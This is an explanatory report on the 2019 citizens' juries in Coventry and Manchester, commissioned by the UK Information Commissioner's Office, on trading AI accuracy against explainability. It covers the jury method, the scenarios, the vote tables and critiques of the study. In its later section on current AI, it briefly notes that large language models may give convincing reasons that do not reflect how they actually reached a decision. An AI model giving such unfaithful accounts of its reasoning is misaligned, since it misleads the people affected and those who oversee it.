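# The 2019 citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions, held for the UK Information Commissioner's Office

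## Ned Crosby's citizens' jury method and the request for AI guidance, 1971 to 2018

In early 2019 two groups of 18 people, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each spent five days considering whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system should explain its decisions, even if that makes them less accurate. Each group was a citizens' jury, a small cross-section of the public whom organisers pay to hear evidence for several days, deliberate and answer a set policy question. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries jointly with the NIHR Greater Manchester Patient Safety Translational Research Centre at the University of Manchester (here called the Manchester patient-safety centre). The ICO was preparing guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*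 (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reported that most jurors put accuracy first for two medical decisions, but that for hiring and criminal justice most chose a system that gave at least some explanation.

### The problem Crosby wanted to solve

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, conceived the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics at the University of Minnesota. According to *Episode 1*, an interview page from newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs such juries itself, Crosby was responding to a worry about moral relativism, roughly the view that no moral judgement is better founded than its rivals. If that view is right, a question such as whether to fight in Vietnam has no answer beyond what each person feels. Crosby thought people could do better by reasoning together. Gastil (2022), a friend and collaborator, recalled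 in the obituary *Ned Crosby, 1936-2022* that Crosby concluded that a randomly selected body of citizens, deliberating together, answers moral policy questions better than a skilled technocrat or a wise philosopher.

According to the Jefferson Center's *Our History*, Crosby aimed to "enhance reason and empathy among citizens" as they discussed a policy or evaluated candidates for office. In *Voting in a Functional Democracy* (2020), Crosby described a small 1994 jury on children at risk. For four days, the participants were unwilling to invest in programmes for "their" children. Then they began to talk about "our" children. One story from the method's inventor is weak evidence that the method works, but it shows that Crosby thought the extra days gave jurors time to develop empathy.

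Crosby set up the Jefferson Center in 1974 to refine the process, and the first jury met that year. Peter Dienel, a German sociologist, had invented a very similar process, the "planning cell". Crosby (2007), in *Peter C. Dienel*, dated Dienel's idea to 1969 or 1970 and the first planning cell to 1971, and credited him with pioneering the whole movement. The two men did not hear of each other until 1985.

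### How a jury works

The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* describes how organisers choose a jury. They start with a pool of randomly selected people and pick a stratified sample from it, meaning a group that resembles the community in characteristics such as age, education, race, place of residence and political affiliation. A jury usually has fifteen to twenty-four people, which is large enough to include a range of views and small enough for quieter jurors to be heard.

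The jurors receive a set question, often called the charge. Bryant and Hall (2017) warned in their *Citizens Jury Literature Review* for the Scottish Health Council that too broad a question may produce only broad recommendations, while too narrow a question may make jurors feel they are not allowed to consider the wider context.

The jurors then hear from expert witnesses, some of whom give background while others argue for a position. All witnesses must leave ample time for the jurors' questions. Trained moderators, or facilitators, keep the discussion on the jury's question and stop any one juror from dominating it, without steering the group towards an answer. The jurors also rate the staff for fairness every day. After three to six days, the jurors give their recommendations in their own words, which makes it harder for staff or sponsors to change the findings to suit themselves.

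In *Citizens Juries*, a chapter that applied the process to nuclear waste facilities, Crosby (1995) judged it by standards of fairness and competence derived from the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Roughly, a process is fair if everyone has the same chance to take part, and competent if the group has what it needs to reach a sound judgement. Neither is guaranteed, since whoever writes the question and picks the witnesses has a large influence on what the jurors hear. Atwood and Bozentko (2025), who facilitated both of the 2019 juries, list bias, representation and independence among the challenges of running a jury in *Citizens’ Juries*. A jury's small size is another difficulty, as Crosby came to think that voters would more readily accept an assembly of 160 people as "more like us" than a jury of 24.

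Citizens' juries and opinion polls measure different things. newDemocracy Foundation's *What is a Citizens' Jury?* contrasts a poll's four-minute telephone call with a jury's 40 hours of meetings. The political scientist James Fishkin, whom Bryant and Hall quote, separates "raw" opinion from "refined" opinion, which people hold after testing it against competing arguments and information. A poll measures raw opinion, while a jury is meant to show what people would think if they had the time and the evidence. Its verdict is therefore a poor guide to what the public thinks today, and a few dozen people would be too small a sample for that purpose.

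A focus group is more like a jury, since its members talk to one another. But researchers generally hold a focus group for an hour or two, to learn how people see a subject. Its members do not usually cross-examine specialists, and nobody expects them to reach a verdict.

A citizens' jury resembles a court jury mainly in that it hears witnesses and uses ordinary people as judges. Its jurors consider an issue instead of judging a person, and they question the witnesses themselves. The organisers select jurors to mirror the population, and the verdict is not binding. Advocates still hope citizens' juries can gain some of the court jury's standing. newDemocracy Foundation argues that the public accepts a murder verdict without going through the evidence because fellow citizens had the time and information to do so, and that a policy jury can earn the same trust. That may be so, but people would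 first need to have heard of the policy jury.

Van der Veer and colleagues consider the method particularly effective for questions that centre on a trade-off between values. The reasoning goes back to Crosby's thesis years. A computer scientist can estimate how many more mistakes one system will make than another, but has no special authority to decide how many extra mistakes are worth accepting in return for knowing the reasons for a system's decisions. On that view, citizens should weigh the trade-off using facts supplied by experts.

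### From Minnesota to Manchester

Citizens' juries reached the UK in the mid-1990s, when bodies such as the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, took them up. In the United States, the Jefferson Center held a service mark on "Citizens Jury" to prevent improper use, but elsewhere people applied the term to all sorts of events, whether or not they followed the original method. Bryant and Hall cite a review of 66 juries on health policy, two thirds of which lasted only one or two days. The juries that Gordon Brown, then prime minister, promoted in 2007 took less than a day.

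Manchester's juries kept closer to the original because the Jefferson Center helped to run them. The local partner was Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a community interest company (a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose) led by Malcolm Oswald, who also held a post in the university's law school. In 2016 university researchers worked with both organisations to hold two three-day juries on health data. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, 2018) describes them in detail. The organisers followed the Jefferson Center's manual, and Kyle Bozentko, a member of the Center's staff, was a facilitator, as he was again in 2019.

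The question was how far patients should control access to their records for purposes other than their own care, such as research. The project board spent nine months planning and refining it. Five witnesses appeared before both juries. Two were impartial and were told to keep to facts. A general practitioner explained what patient records contain, and Dawn Monaghan, a manager at the ICO, explained the law that protects them. The other three could also appeal to values. One argued for wider use of records, one argued for stronger patient control, and an ethicist gave arguments on both sides. The organisers told the jurors which kind of witness they were hearing, so that they could distinguish factual evidence from advocacy.

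Of the 34 people who finished, 33 supported the use of records for research, and 24 of those wanted patients to have the right to opt out. Many had changed their minds about who should get access, with 17 becoming more willing to share data for public benefit and two moving towards more patient control. Tully linked these shifts to the jurors becoming better informed. That is plausible, but no comparison group heard different witnesses, so the persuasiveness of particular speakers may also have contributed.

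The Manchester researchers later held a third jury on health data, this time including commercial uses. By 2018 they had a working partnership with Oswald's company and the Jefferson Center, and the ICO had supplied one of their witnesses.

### The black box and the law

The ICO's need for a jury began with a government review of how to grow the UK's AI industry. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI researcher Jérôme Pesenti published the independent report in October 2017. They recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, should "develop a framework for explaining processes, services and decisions delivered by AI". The aim was transparency and accountability, though the recommendation was one of several meant to support the uptake of AI. In its AI Sector Deal of April 2018, the government gave the two bodies the task of writing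 guidance together, which they called Project ExplAIn. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, from June 2019, describes this history.

The request arose from what people in the field call the "black box" problem. In older software, a programmer writes the rules, and anyone who can read them can say why the program turned down a loan. Many modern AI systems instead use machine learning, in which a developer feeds the system many past cases and the system adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Deep learning, the most complex form, may involve millions of these numbers. An engineer can print out every one and still be unable to say, in terms the applicant would understand, why the loan was refused. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's decision.

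According to *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, from Manchester's Health e-Research Centre (HERC), an explanation can let a person understand a decision, and perhaps contest it, without grasping the technicalities. Explanations also help outsiders check that a system is sound and fair. But the systems that are hardest to explain may also be the most accurate, in which case a rule that demands explanations would lead to more wrong decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the people affected might not welcome that. The organisers built this trade-off into the juries' three imaginary systems, although they knew that some experts regard it as artificial.

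Existing law did not settle the matter. The main text was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law on personal data, which applied in the UK from May 2018. As it stood at the time of the juries, these were the provisions that bore most directly on AI decisions:

| Provision | What it meant for a person facing an automated decision |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 to 15 | A right to know that a solely automated decision is being made, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
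| Article 22 | A right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Article 22(3) | Where such decisions do go ahead, safeguards that include human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | A right to an explanation of a solely automated decision after it has been made |

The last row is from a recital, a passage in the preamble to an EU law that helps readers interpret the articles but is not binding by itself. Van der Veer and colleagues note that legislators removed the right to an explanation from the binding articles during negotiations. That left a binding duty to give meaningful information about a system's logic, and a non-binding statement that people should be able to learn why it had decided as it did in their own case. These provisions also concerned *solely* automated decisions.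 Organisations often use AI to advise a member of staff who then makes the decision, and the GDPR had far fewer specific rules for that. American lenders, by comparison, already had a binding duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give specific reasons when they refused someone a loan.

The ICO wanted guidance that would help organisations meet both their legal duties and people's expectations, so it had to find out what people expected. It had little research to draw on. According to van der Veer and colleagues, nobody had yet studied how people trade accuracy against explainability when an AI system makes decisions about them.

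### Why a jury

The ICO accepted that surveys and focus groups gauge public opinion efficiently, but judged them less useful here because AI decisions are complex and it wanted people to explore the issues in depth. Tully had made much the same case about health records, a subject many survey respondents know little about. The evidence for that case included work by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which compared a survey of 2,017 people with 16 focus groups. People in the groups changed their minds after learning only slightly more about how organisations use data. Nearly everyone would tick a survey box saying that explanations are important, even if they had never heard of machine learning. The ICO needed to know whether people would still think so if getting an explanation meant giving something else up, and why.

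The Manchester patient-safety centre was interested in the same question because of AI's use in medicine. AI tools were entering the National Health Service (NHS), and some people predicted that they would replace radiologists. The centre thought AI might greatly change clinical decision-making but also create new risks to patients, from algorithms that nobody fully understood. It was already studying public attitudes to AI in healthcare. It wanted to test whether ordinary people could contribute to a policy this technically and ethically difficult, and whether they would judge medical decisions differently from other kinds. The two bodies shared the funding, and the project began in September 2018 with a plan for four scenarios, two medical and two non-medical.

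## How the two juries were set up in early 2019

The Coventry jury met from 18 to 22 February 2019 and the Manchester jury from 25 February to 1 March. Citizens' Juries c.i.c. gave both juries the same materials, questions and witnesses, and the same two facilitators led the discussions. This meant that any view the two juries shared would be less likely to depend on who the jurors were.

### Recruiting 36 jurors

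The organisers advertised for jurors on the job website Indeed in both cities, and on a volunteering website in Coventry. Van der Veer and colleagues report that 451 people applied, 271 in Manchester and 180 in Coventry. For each city the organisers drew up a shortlist of 18 people whose mix of age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment resembled that of England's population in the census. They then telephoned those people to check that they understood the task, could attend all week, and had no special knowledge of the subject or stake in the answer. Each juror received £500 for the five days, plus £25 for expenses.

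The organisers also wanted the jurors' starting attitudes to match the public's. They borrowed a question from a YouGov survey of 2,074 adults for the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, a British charity. The question was how comfortable people were with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Of the 36 jurors, 23 (64%) were "not very" or "not at all" comfortable, the same share as in the survey. In the same survey, 60% of people opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice, the two non-medical fields that the juries later considered.

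The jurors matched the census less closely. A third had a degree, compared with 27% of the population, and a quarter were not white, compared with 15%. But in a group of 36, these gaps amount to only two to four people.

How the jurors were recruited is a bigger concern. Thirty-two of them (89%) came through the job website, two through the volunteering website and two by word of mouth. Anyone who was not looking for work online had little chance of hearing about the juries. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the juries may have included too few people over 75, fewer than half of whom used the internet in 2019. The Jefferson Center's page on the project lists the recruitment method as "random selection" in its summary, but mentions radio, newspaper and job advertisements in the text below. The journal article is the better guide because it counts the jurors by route. According to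 the article, the organisers chose a balanced group from people who had answered an advertisement, whereas Crosby's method starts from a randomly selected pool.

### Five days of evidence

The jurors spent the first two days on background. After some guidelines and a practice exercise, they discussed their views of AI and watched *The Joy of AI*, a 2018 BBC documentary. The first witness, Sofia Olhede, professor of statistics at University College London, spoke about the balance between accuracy and explanation. On the second day Rhiannon Webster, an information lawyer at the firm DAC Beachcroft, covered data protection law. Both witnesses had to give neutral accounts.

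The organisers assigned each of the next two witnesses a side to argue. Andre Freitas, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Manchester, argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, argued for explanations. The jurors then listed reasons for each priority.

On days three and four, the jurors worked through one scenario each morning and another each afternoon. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University London, told them neutrally how AI would work in each setting and what kind of explanation each system might give. They also watched a video interview with someone who knew the field at first hand. Small groups wrote the advantages and disadvantages of each system on flip charts and marked the ones that mattered most. Each juror then voted anonymously on three questions:

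- how important it is for an individual to receive an explanation of the automated decision
- how much it would matter if the organisation chose System C, which would give almost no explanation
- which of the three systems the organisation should choose

Jurors could type in up to three reasons for their choice of system. On the last day they answered general questions, such as whether AI decisions need the same kind of explanation as human ones, and each jury agreed a report in its own words. All 36 jurors voted on the fourth scenario.

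Citizens' Juries c.i.c. also recruited an oversight panel of three people who knew the subject and had no stake in the result. The panel checked the scenarios, witnesses' briefs and slides, questionnaires and planned activities for bias towards either accuracy or explainability.

The research team tried to keep the people who ran the juries out of the analysis. Three Manchester researchers who had not designed or run the juries watched the sessions, took notes and sorted the jurors' reasons into themes. The separation was incomplete, because Malcolm Oswald, whose company ran the juries, analysed the votes, and Niels Peek, another organiser, helped refine the themes. Sorting reasons into themes leaves more room for bias than counting votes does.

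### The four scenarios and Systems A, B and C

In the *stroke* scenario, an NHS system compares a patient's symptoms, medical history and brain scans with data from earlier patients. It decides whether the patient has had a stroke and, if so, its type, location and severity. Neuroradiologists do this well, but hospitals do not always have one available, and emergency doctors are less accurate.

The *kidney transplantation* scenario also concerned the NHS. The system sorts patients on the waiting list into low, medium and high risk of rejecting a new kidney, and only the low-risk group gets priority.

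In the *recruitment* scenario, a private company uses an AI system with data on its existing staff to predict which applicants will become "high-performing" employees, and then interviews those applicants. The system replaces manual shortlisting and a first telephone interview.

The *criminal justice* scenario was based on a system then being trialled in the UK. The system selected people charged with minor, non-violent, non-sexual offences for a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure.

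In every scenario the organisation could choose between the same three imaginary systems:

| | How it works | Accuracy | Explanation | Errors in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | "If-then" rules written by human experts, with no machine learning | 75%, below a human expert | Full: anyone can trace the reasoning from start to end | 250 |
| System B | A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees learned from data | 85%, like a human expert | Partial: it is clear which facts mattered, but not how | 150 |
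| System C | A deep neural network learned from a large dataset | 95%, above a human expert | None | 50 |

System B gave partial explanations. A rejected job applicant might learn from it that length of experience affected the decision, but not whether they had too little or too much.

As the last column shows, an organisation that moves from System A to System C avoids 200 errors in every 1,000 decisions. But System C still makes 50 errors, and the people affected get no reasons, so they would find it hard to challenge the result. System A makes 250 errors, but everyone affected can find out why, and some could use the reasons to get the decision changed. If none of System C's errors were corrected, people would have to correct 200 of System A's 250 to do equally well. Correcting four in five would be hard even where there is time to appeal, which a stroke patient does not have.

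Van der Veer and colleagues chose the percentages to give jurors a clear and consistent choice, not to estimate real performance. They kept the percentages the same throughout, so the accuracy figures could not explain any difference between jurors' choices about kidney transplants and job applications. However, a single percentage does not distinguish between types of error. Missing a stroke is usually worse than suspecting one that never happened, but a juror could not tell from "95% accurate" which of these errors made up the other 5%.

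### How the questions and witnesses may have steered the jurors

The ICO itself published several criticisms of the juries, including that the wording may have led jurors to think like the majority whom a system judges correctly. In March 2019 the ICO discussed the findings with people from companies and public bodies, some of whom doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. They were probably right, but asking jurors to imagine only a wrong result would have biased their answers the other way. People do not know beforehand whether a system will get their case wrong, and it is reasonable for them to care that the chance is one in four with System A and one in twenty with System C. The organisers could have asked jurors to imagine both being judged correctly and being judged wrongly.

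The ICO also accepted that the juries had arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out robustness, which is how well a system performs when conditions change. A hiring system that does well on last year's applicants may do badly on this year's. The omission matters because explanations can help people notice when a system has gone wrong. The organisers told jurors that System C was right 95% of the time, so the jurors had less need for such a check than a hospital relying on a supplier's figures would. The ICO replied that it had wanted to keep things simple, make the three systems clearly different, and learn what people thought of very accurate but opaque systems. It considered such systems rare in 2019 but thought they might become common. It conceded that jurors may have trusted accuracy too much as a result of these choices.

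Van der Veer and colleagues point out a further problem with comparing the medical and non-medical decisions. The videos for the medical scenarios featured a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, a charity. For recruitment and criminal justice, the jurors heard from a recruiter and criminal justice experts, who represented the people who would use the system. They did not hear from a rejected applicant or someone facing a charge. Differences between the jurors' answers for hospitals and for employers may therefore have come partly from who was speaking to them.

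Witnesses can have a large effect on a jury even when they try to be fair. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022), in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, describe a one-day jury of 12 people that they held in summer 2019 on what would make data-driven systems trustworthy. Kennedy, one of two expert witnesses, gave a balanced talk on benefits and risks, ending with the danger that people defer to computers because they seem objective. That risk then dominated the jurors' questions. They had mostly worried about what these systems do, but after the talk they also became concerned with how the systems do it, and their final recommendations included human fail-safes. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that no choice of witness or facilitator is neutral, and that researchers should be open about their influence instead of hoping to remove it.

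The ICO's juries had more protection against this. They heard more witnesses, including two who argued against each other, and they voted anonymously, which made it harder for a facilitator to speak for them. But the Coventry and Manchester juries heard the same witnesses give the same evidence, so their agreement shows only that the result did not depend on one group of jurors. Different witnesses might have led to a different result.

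Those who commission a jury also influence it by deciding what is up for discussion. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a jury they organised in Brussels on an imaginary AI system for rationing electricity during shortages. Because their project was about AI, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI for this at all. One juror complained of "no debate about if AI is necessary". There is no sign that anyone gave such an instruction in Coventry or Manchester. But the ICO and the Manchester patient-safety centre helped to write the scenarios, and jurors could vote only for Systems A, B or C. A juror who wanted a police officer or a recruiter to make the decision could say so in the discussion but could not vote for it. The oversight panel was looking for bias towards either accuracy or explainability, and might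 well have missed the assumption, shared by both sides, that AI would be used.

### Do accuracy and explainability really conflict?

The most basic objection is that the jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation when they could have had both. The ICO also recorded this criticism, under the heading "False dichotomy". Some of the people it consulted argued that organisations can explain even very accurate systems, although it takes more work. A common method is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and offer its reasoning as the explanation.

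In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) also denies that the trade-off is inevitable, but she thinks this is a bad remedy. If the simple model copied the complex one perfectly, nobody would need the complex one. If the two agree only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person receiving it cannot tell which. Rudin wants organisations to use models that people can understand in the first place.

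The argument depends on the kind of data. Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data, where each entry has a clear meaning, such as age or number of convictions. One example is close to the juries' criminal justice scenario. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, is just as accurate. Understanding a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but understanding the results helped the team find and fix errors in the data, which made a significant difference.

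Rudin also questions whether comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018 is a fair way to conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. The juries' comparison was even more lopsided, because System A did not learn from data at all. The jurors never saw the option Rudin recommends, a modern model that learns from data but is simple enough to read.

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in work with images, but maintains that developers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. The trade-off was therefore most realistic for stroke, where the system reads brain scans, and least realistic for recruitment and criminal justice, where the system would work mainly from written records.

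Later work has not settled the dispute. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), more explainable models are generally less accurate, particularly on complex tasks. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two studies that tried to measure this effect. One found that opaque models were more accurate on 16 classification tasks from drug research, but that the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited. The other looked at real policy problems and found no direct trade-off. None of this suggests that a gap of 20 percentage points is typical. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, and suggest that developers of medical systems could show users the results of both.

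The ICO argued in its defence that it could only find out how much explanations mattered to jurors, and why, by giving them a clear choice between two competing priorities. That is a fair way to learn what people value, but someone who would give up an explanation to avoid 200 errors in 1,000 might not do so to avoid ten. A vote for System C therefore gives little support to an organisation that picks an opaque model for a small gain in accuracy.

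The three systems describe today's AI less well than they described AI in 2019. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tables of data that people can interpret. It matched black-box models on two datasets and came slightly behind the best of them on another. The jurors were not offered a system that was both this interpretable and this accurate. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fit the scheme even less. They are deep neural networks, like System C, but they also write out reasons for a decision in clear prose. Those reasons may not reflect how the model reached the decision, so Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations applies here too. A jury meeting now would have to consider a system that is accurate and gives everyone a convincing explanation that may be untrue.

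## What the jurors decided and why

For both medical decisions, a large majority of the 36 jurors chose System C, the most accurate system, which gave no explanations. For recruitment, most chose System B, the middle option, and for criminal justice no system got a majority. The table shows the two juries' combined votes, as van der Veer and colleagues reported them, and the answers to the two questions about how much an explanation matters.

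| Scenario | Called an explanation very or fairly important | Thought it would matter "very much" or "quite a lot" to have almost none | Chose A (full explanation, 75% accurate) | Chose B (partial, 85%) | Chose C (none, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplantation | 13 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 24 | 22 | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 26 | 26 | 15 | 13 | 8 |

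The first question did not mention accuracy, and some jurors who called an explanation important gave it up when it meant less accuracy. In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three chose a system that offered one, so at least ten of the 13 voted to do without it. The jurors' answers to the second question were closer to their votes, since only four thought it would matter much if the NHS chose System C.

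On criminal justice, 26 jurors called an explanation at least fairly important, including 17 who called it very important. Only 15 chose System A, so at least 11 of the 26 chose a system that gave a partial explanation or none. On recruitment, 24 jurors called an explanation important, but 27 chose System A or B, which both gave some explanation. At least three must therefore have chosen one of these systems for other reasons.

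Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that jurors put more emphasis on explanation in criminal justice. System A did come first, but with only 15 of the 36 votes, two more than System B. If the eight jurors who chose System C all preferred B to A, B would have won a straight contest with A by 21 votes to 15.

The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment. Manchester's 18 jurors split evenly, six for each system, while in Coventry 14 voted for System B, three for System C and one for System A. Coventry's votes therefore gave System B its overall majority. If all 36 jurors had voted independently and preferences had been the same in both cities, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 2% of the time. One such gap among four scenarios is not very surprising. The jurors had also spent most of a week talking to one another, so a persuasive argument in one room could have changed several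 votes at once.

### Why jurors gave up explanations in hospital

Jurors who favoured System C for stroke argued mainly that it would save lives. One Coventry juror ranked explanation below accuracy because treatment and aftercare depend on a correct diagnosis. Jurors also cited speed and the shortage of specialists. Some thought an accurate automated system was fairer than an explainable one because patients would get the same quality of diagnosis when no specialist was on duty.

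Jurors also doubted that stroke patients would miss the explanation. Doctors do not normally explain how they reached the diagnosis, and one juror recalled evidence that most patients never ask. For the medical scenarios, the ICO also recorded arguments that explanations could come later, after doctors had dealt with the problem, and that they would be of limited use because patients could not change the facts behind the decision. Some jurors who chose System B disagreed with the last argument because they thought knowing which facts mattered might help a patient avoid a second stroke.

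Several jurors worried about how System C would affect doctors. One argued that doctors using a machine that was almost always right would stop trusting their own judgement and follow the machine even when it was wrong, especially if it gave no reasons. Others feared that doctors would lose their skills. A Coventry group asked who would be responsible if a wrong diagnosis killed someone. Questions of responsibility came up only in the medical scenarios, which were also where jurors most readily accepted a system that gave no explanations.

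When considering kidney transplants, jurors thought more about waste than speed. If a patient's body rejects a kidney, the patient goes back on the waiting list, someone else has missed the chance to receive that kidney, and the NHS pays for extra drugs. A Coventry group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to hear about the win but not the order of the balls. The comparison fits patients who are offered a kidney, but those the system gave no priority would have more reason to ask why.

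Jurors expected a doctor to deliver the decision and answer questions about it. One approved of System C because it left the sympathetic side of the work to the doctor. Another thought an explanation was relevant only if a case went wrong and led to an enquiry. Neither comment addresses the problem that System C cannot give reasons for its decisions, so the doctor could not tell a patient why they had missed out, and the enquiry could not find out either.

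The jurors also noticed a possible bias in the kidney data. Only people well enough for a transplant receive one, so there are few records of how sicker patients would have fared, although some of them might have benefited. A system can therefore be accurate for past transplant patients but inaccurate for kinds of patients who rarely appear in its data. One juror expected the result to favour those who were already healthy and to widen health inequalities. The kidney vote was still the most one-sided of the four.

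### Why they wanted explanations from employers and the police

Jurors valued accuracy less in recruitment because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. They thought a more accurate system would mainly help recruitment companies' reputations and might not do much for applicants. An explanation would give rejected applicants something to work on. One juror said feedback would motivate them to improve their skills, and another thought it would also help employers and the economy.

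Despite these good reasons for wanting a full explanation, most jurors chose the partial one. A Coventry group pointed out that, under System B, applicants might learn that they had missed the essential criteria without learning which one to work on. The Coventry jury still gave System B 14 of its 18 votes, partly because the system seemed likely to find suitable candidates and would let people see and correct some of the biases in its data.

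Jurors disagreed about whether AI would make hiring more or less biased. Some thought that a system would treat all applicants alike, whereas human recruiters are often biased. Others replied that a system learns from past decisions and so repeats their faults. A Manchester juror added that a search for "high flyers" could overlook honesty and attitude, which also make a good employee. Making the system more accurate would not address that criticism, which is about what the employer has told it to look for.

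Criminal justice produced the most passionate debate. Jurors who favoured System A wanted defendants to know which parts of their behaviour to address during rehabilitation. They thought that clear reasons would also help victims and might ease restorative justice, in which offenders and victims discuss the harm and how to repair it. According to HERC, jurors also argued that an explanation was necessary to prove that the system was unbiased. One juror considered accuracy less important here because the data were so subjective.

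The case for System C was that it would better identify people likely to reoffend, reducing the risk to the public, and would remove the prejudices of individual officers. Jurors were also surprised by how long people wait for a court hearing, which made a quick decision more attractive.

Some jurors seem to have supported System A because they wanted human judgement. A Manchester group expected it to bring more contact with officers, who would take feelings and remorse into account. Another juror trusted the custody sergeant's experience of offenders, and a third doubted that AI could detect anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. But System A was an automated set of rules, and nothing in its design allowed it to detect remorse. Jurors who wanted a person to decide had no such option, and may have seen System A as the nearest substitute because humans had written its rules.

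At least one juror also got a basic fact wrong, praising System A in the criminal justice scenario for matching human accuracy at greater speed, although the organisers had specified that it was less accurate than a human expert. One such mistake does not discredit the 36 votes, but a few would matter because System A led by only two.

The ICO found that jurors often cited saving money and staff time as reasons to do without explanations. Some also thought explanations might be too complicated, or might come when people were in no state to take them in.

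### What they concluded about AI decisions in general

On the last day, no juror thought organisations should provide an explanation in every context, and most said the balance between accuracy and explanation depended on the circumstances.

Most jurors also thought that explaining an AI decision mattered less where a human decision-maker would not normally give reasons, and only one juror wanted an explanation in such cases. Where people usually do give reasons, most jurors wanted AI explanations to be similar to human ones, so that the public could understand and trust them.

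This standard fits the votes fairly well, since doctors rarely explain how they identified a stroke, while jurors expected a rejected applicant to get some feedback. One weakness is that a doctor can usually give reasons when a patient or a court asks, but System C could not. Treating it like a doctor would therefore leave patients less able to get an explanation than they are now.

The jurors then suggested ways to build confidence in AI decisions. Education and public awareness accounted for 40% of the suggestions, and for six of the ten that jurors ranked most effective. They proposed using schools, broadcasters and social media to explain how these systems work, their benefits and common misconceptions about them. Few said who should do this, and those who did most often named the government.

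The jurors may have got the idea from their own week on the jury. According to HERC, they arrived fearing unemployment, hacking and robots taking over, then realised that lenders and dating apps already used AI. One Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center that the subject had been "absolutely unfamiliar and daunting" but they now felt like "quite an expert". In a statement to their neighbours, the Manchester jurors wrote that the week had shown them how AI affects people and "how we can protect ourselves".

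### How far the votes can be trusted

If the 36 jurors had been a random sample voting independently, the 15 votes for System A in criminal justice would be compatible with support from about 27% to 58% of the population. That range is too wide to show whether the public would prefer System A or System B. The difference between fields is much clearer. By the same calculation, support for System C would be between about 78% and 97% for kidney transplants, but between 12% and 38% for criminal justice.

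Even these ranges are too narrow, because the jurors were not a random sample and their votes were not independent. Each group of 18 had shared the same discussions. The two juries' agreement on three scenarios is reassuring, although they had also heard the same witnesses.

The witnesses may also partly explain the contrast, since they spoke for patients in the medical scenarios and for the systems' users in the other two. It is unclear how this affected the votes. Hearing from someone waiting for a kidney might make jurors want the best possible match, or it might make them want reasons for a refusal. Hearing from a recruiter might persuade them to value efficiency, or it might make them sympathise with the applicant. Only a jury that heard the same kinds of witness in every scenario could settle this.

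One researcher sorted the jurors' reasons into themes, a second independently coded a random tenth of the material, and the team settled disagreements by majority. The team did not ask the jurors whether the themes reflected their views. Van der Veer and colleagues found that the juries' own reports strongly matched the themes, which is somewhat reassuring. But the themes show the range of arguments better than how common each argument was, since one juror's argument can appear beside one that many shared.

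### Other surveys and juries

Most surveys of doctors and patients have found more enthusiasm for explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Doctors may also have to answer for a decision, whereas patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. These patients generally welcomed AI but preferred explainable systems, with physicians leading the decisions.

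Conjoint surveys come closer to the juries' method. Respondents choose between imaginary products that differ in several ways, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) used this method to study the trade-off between performance and explanation. Researchers in Singapore later adapted their questionnaire for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. They asked people to imagine a hospital admission and pick one of three AI systems that differed in six respects.

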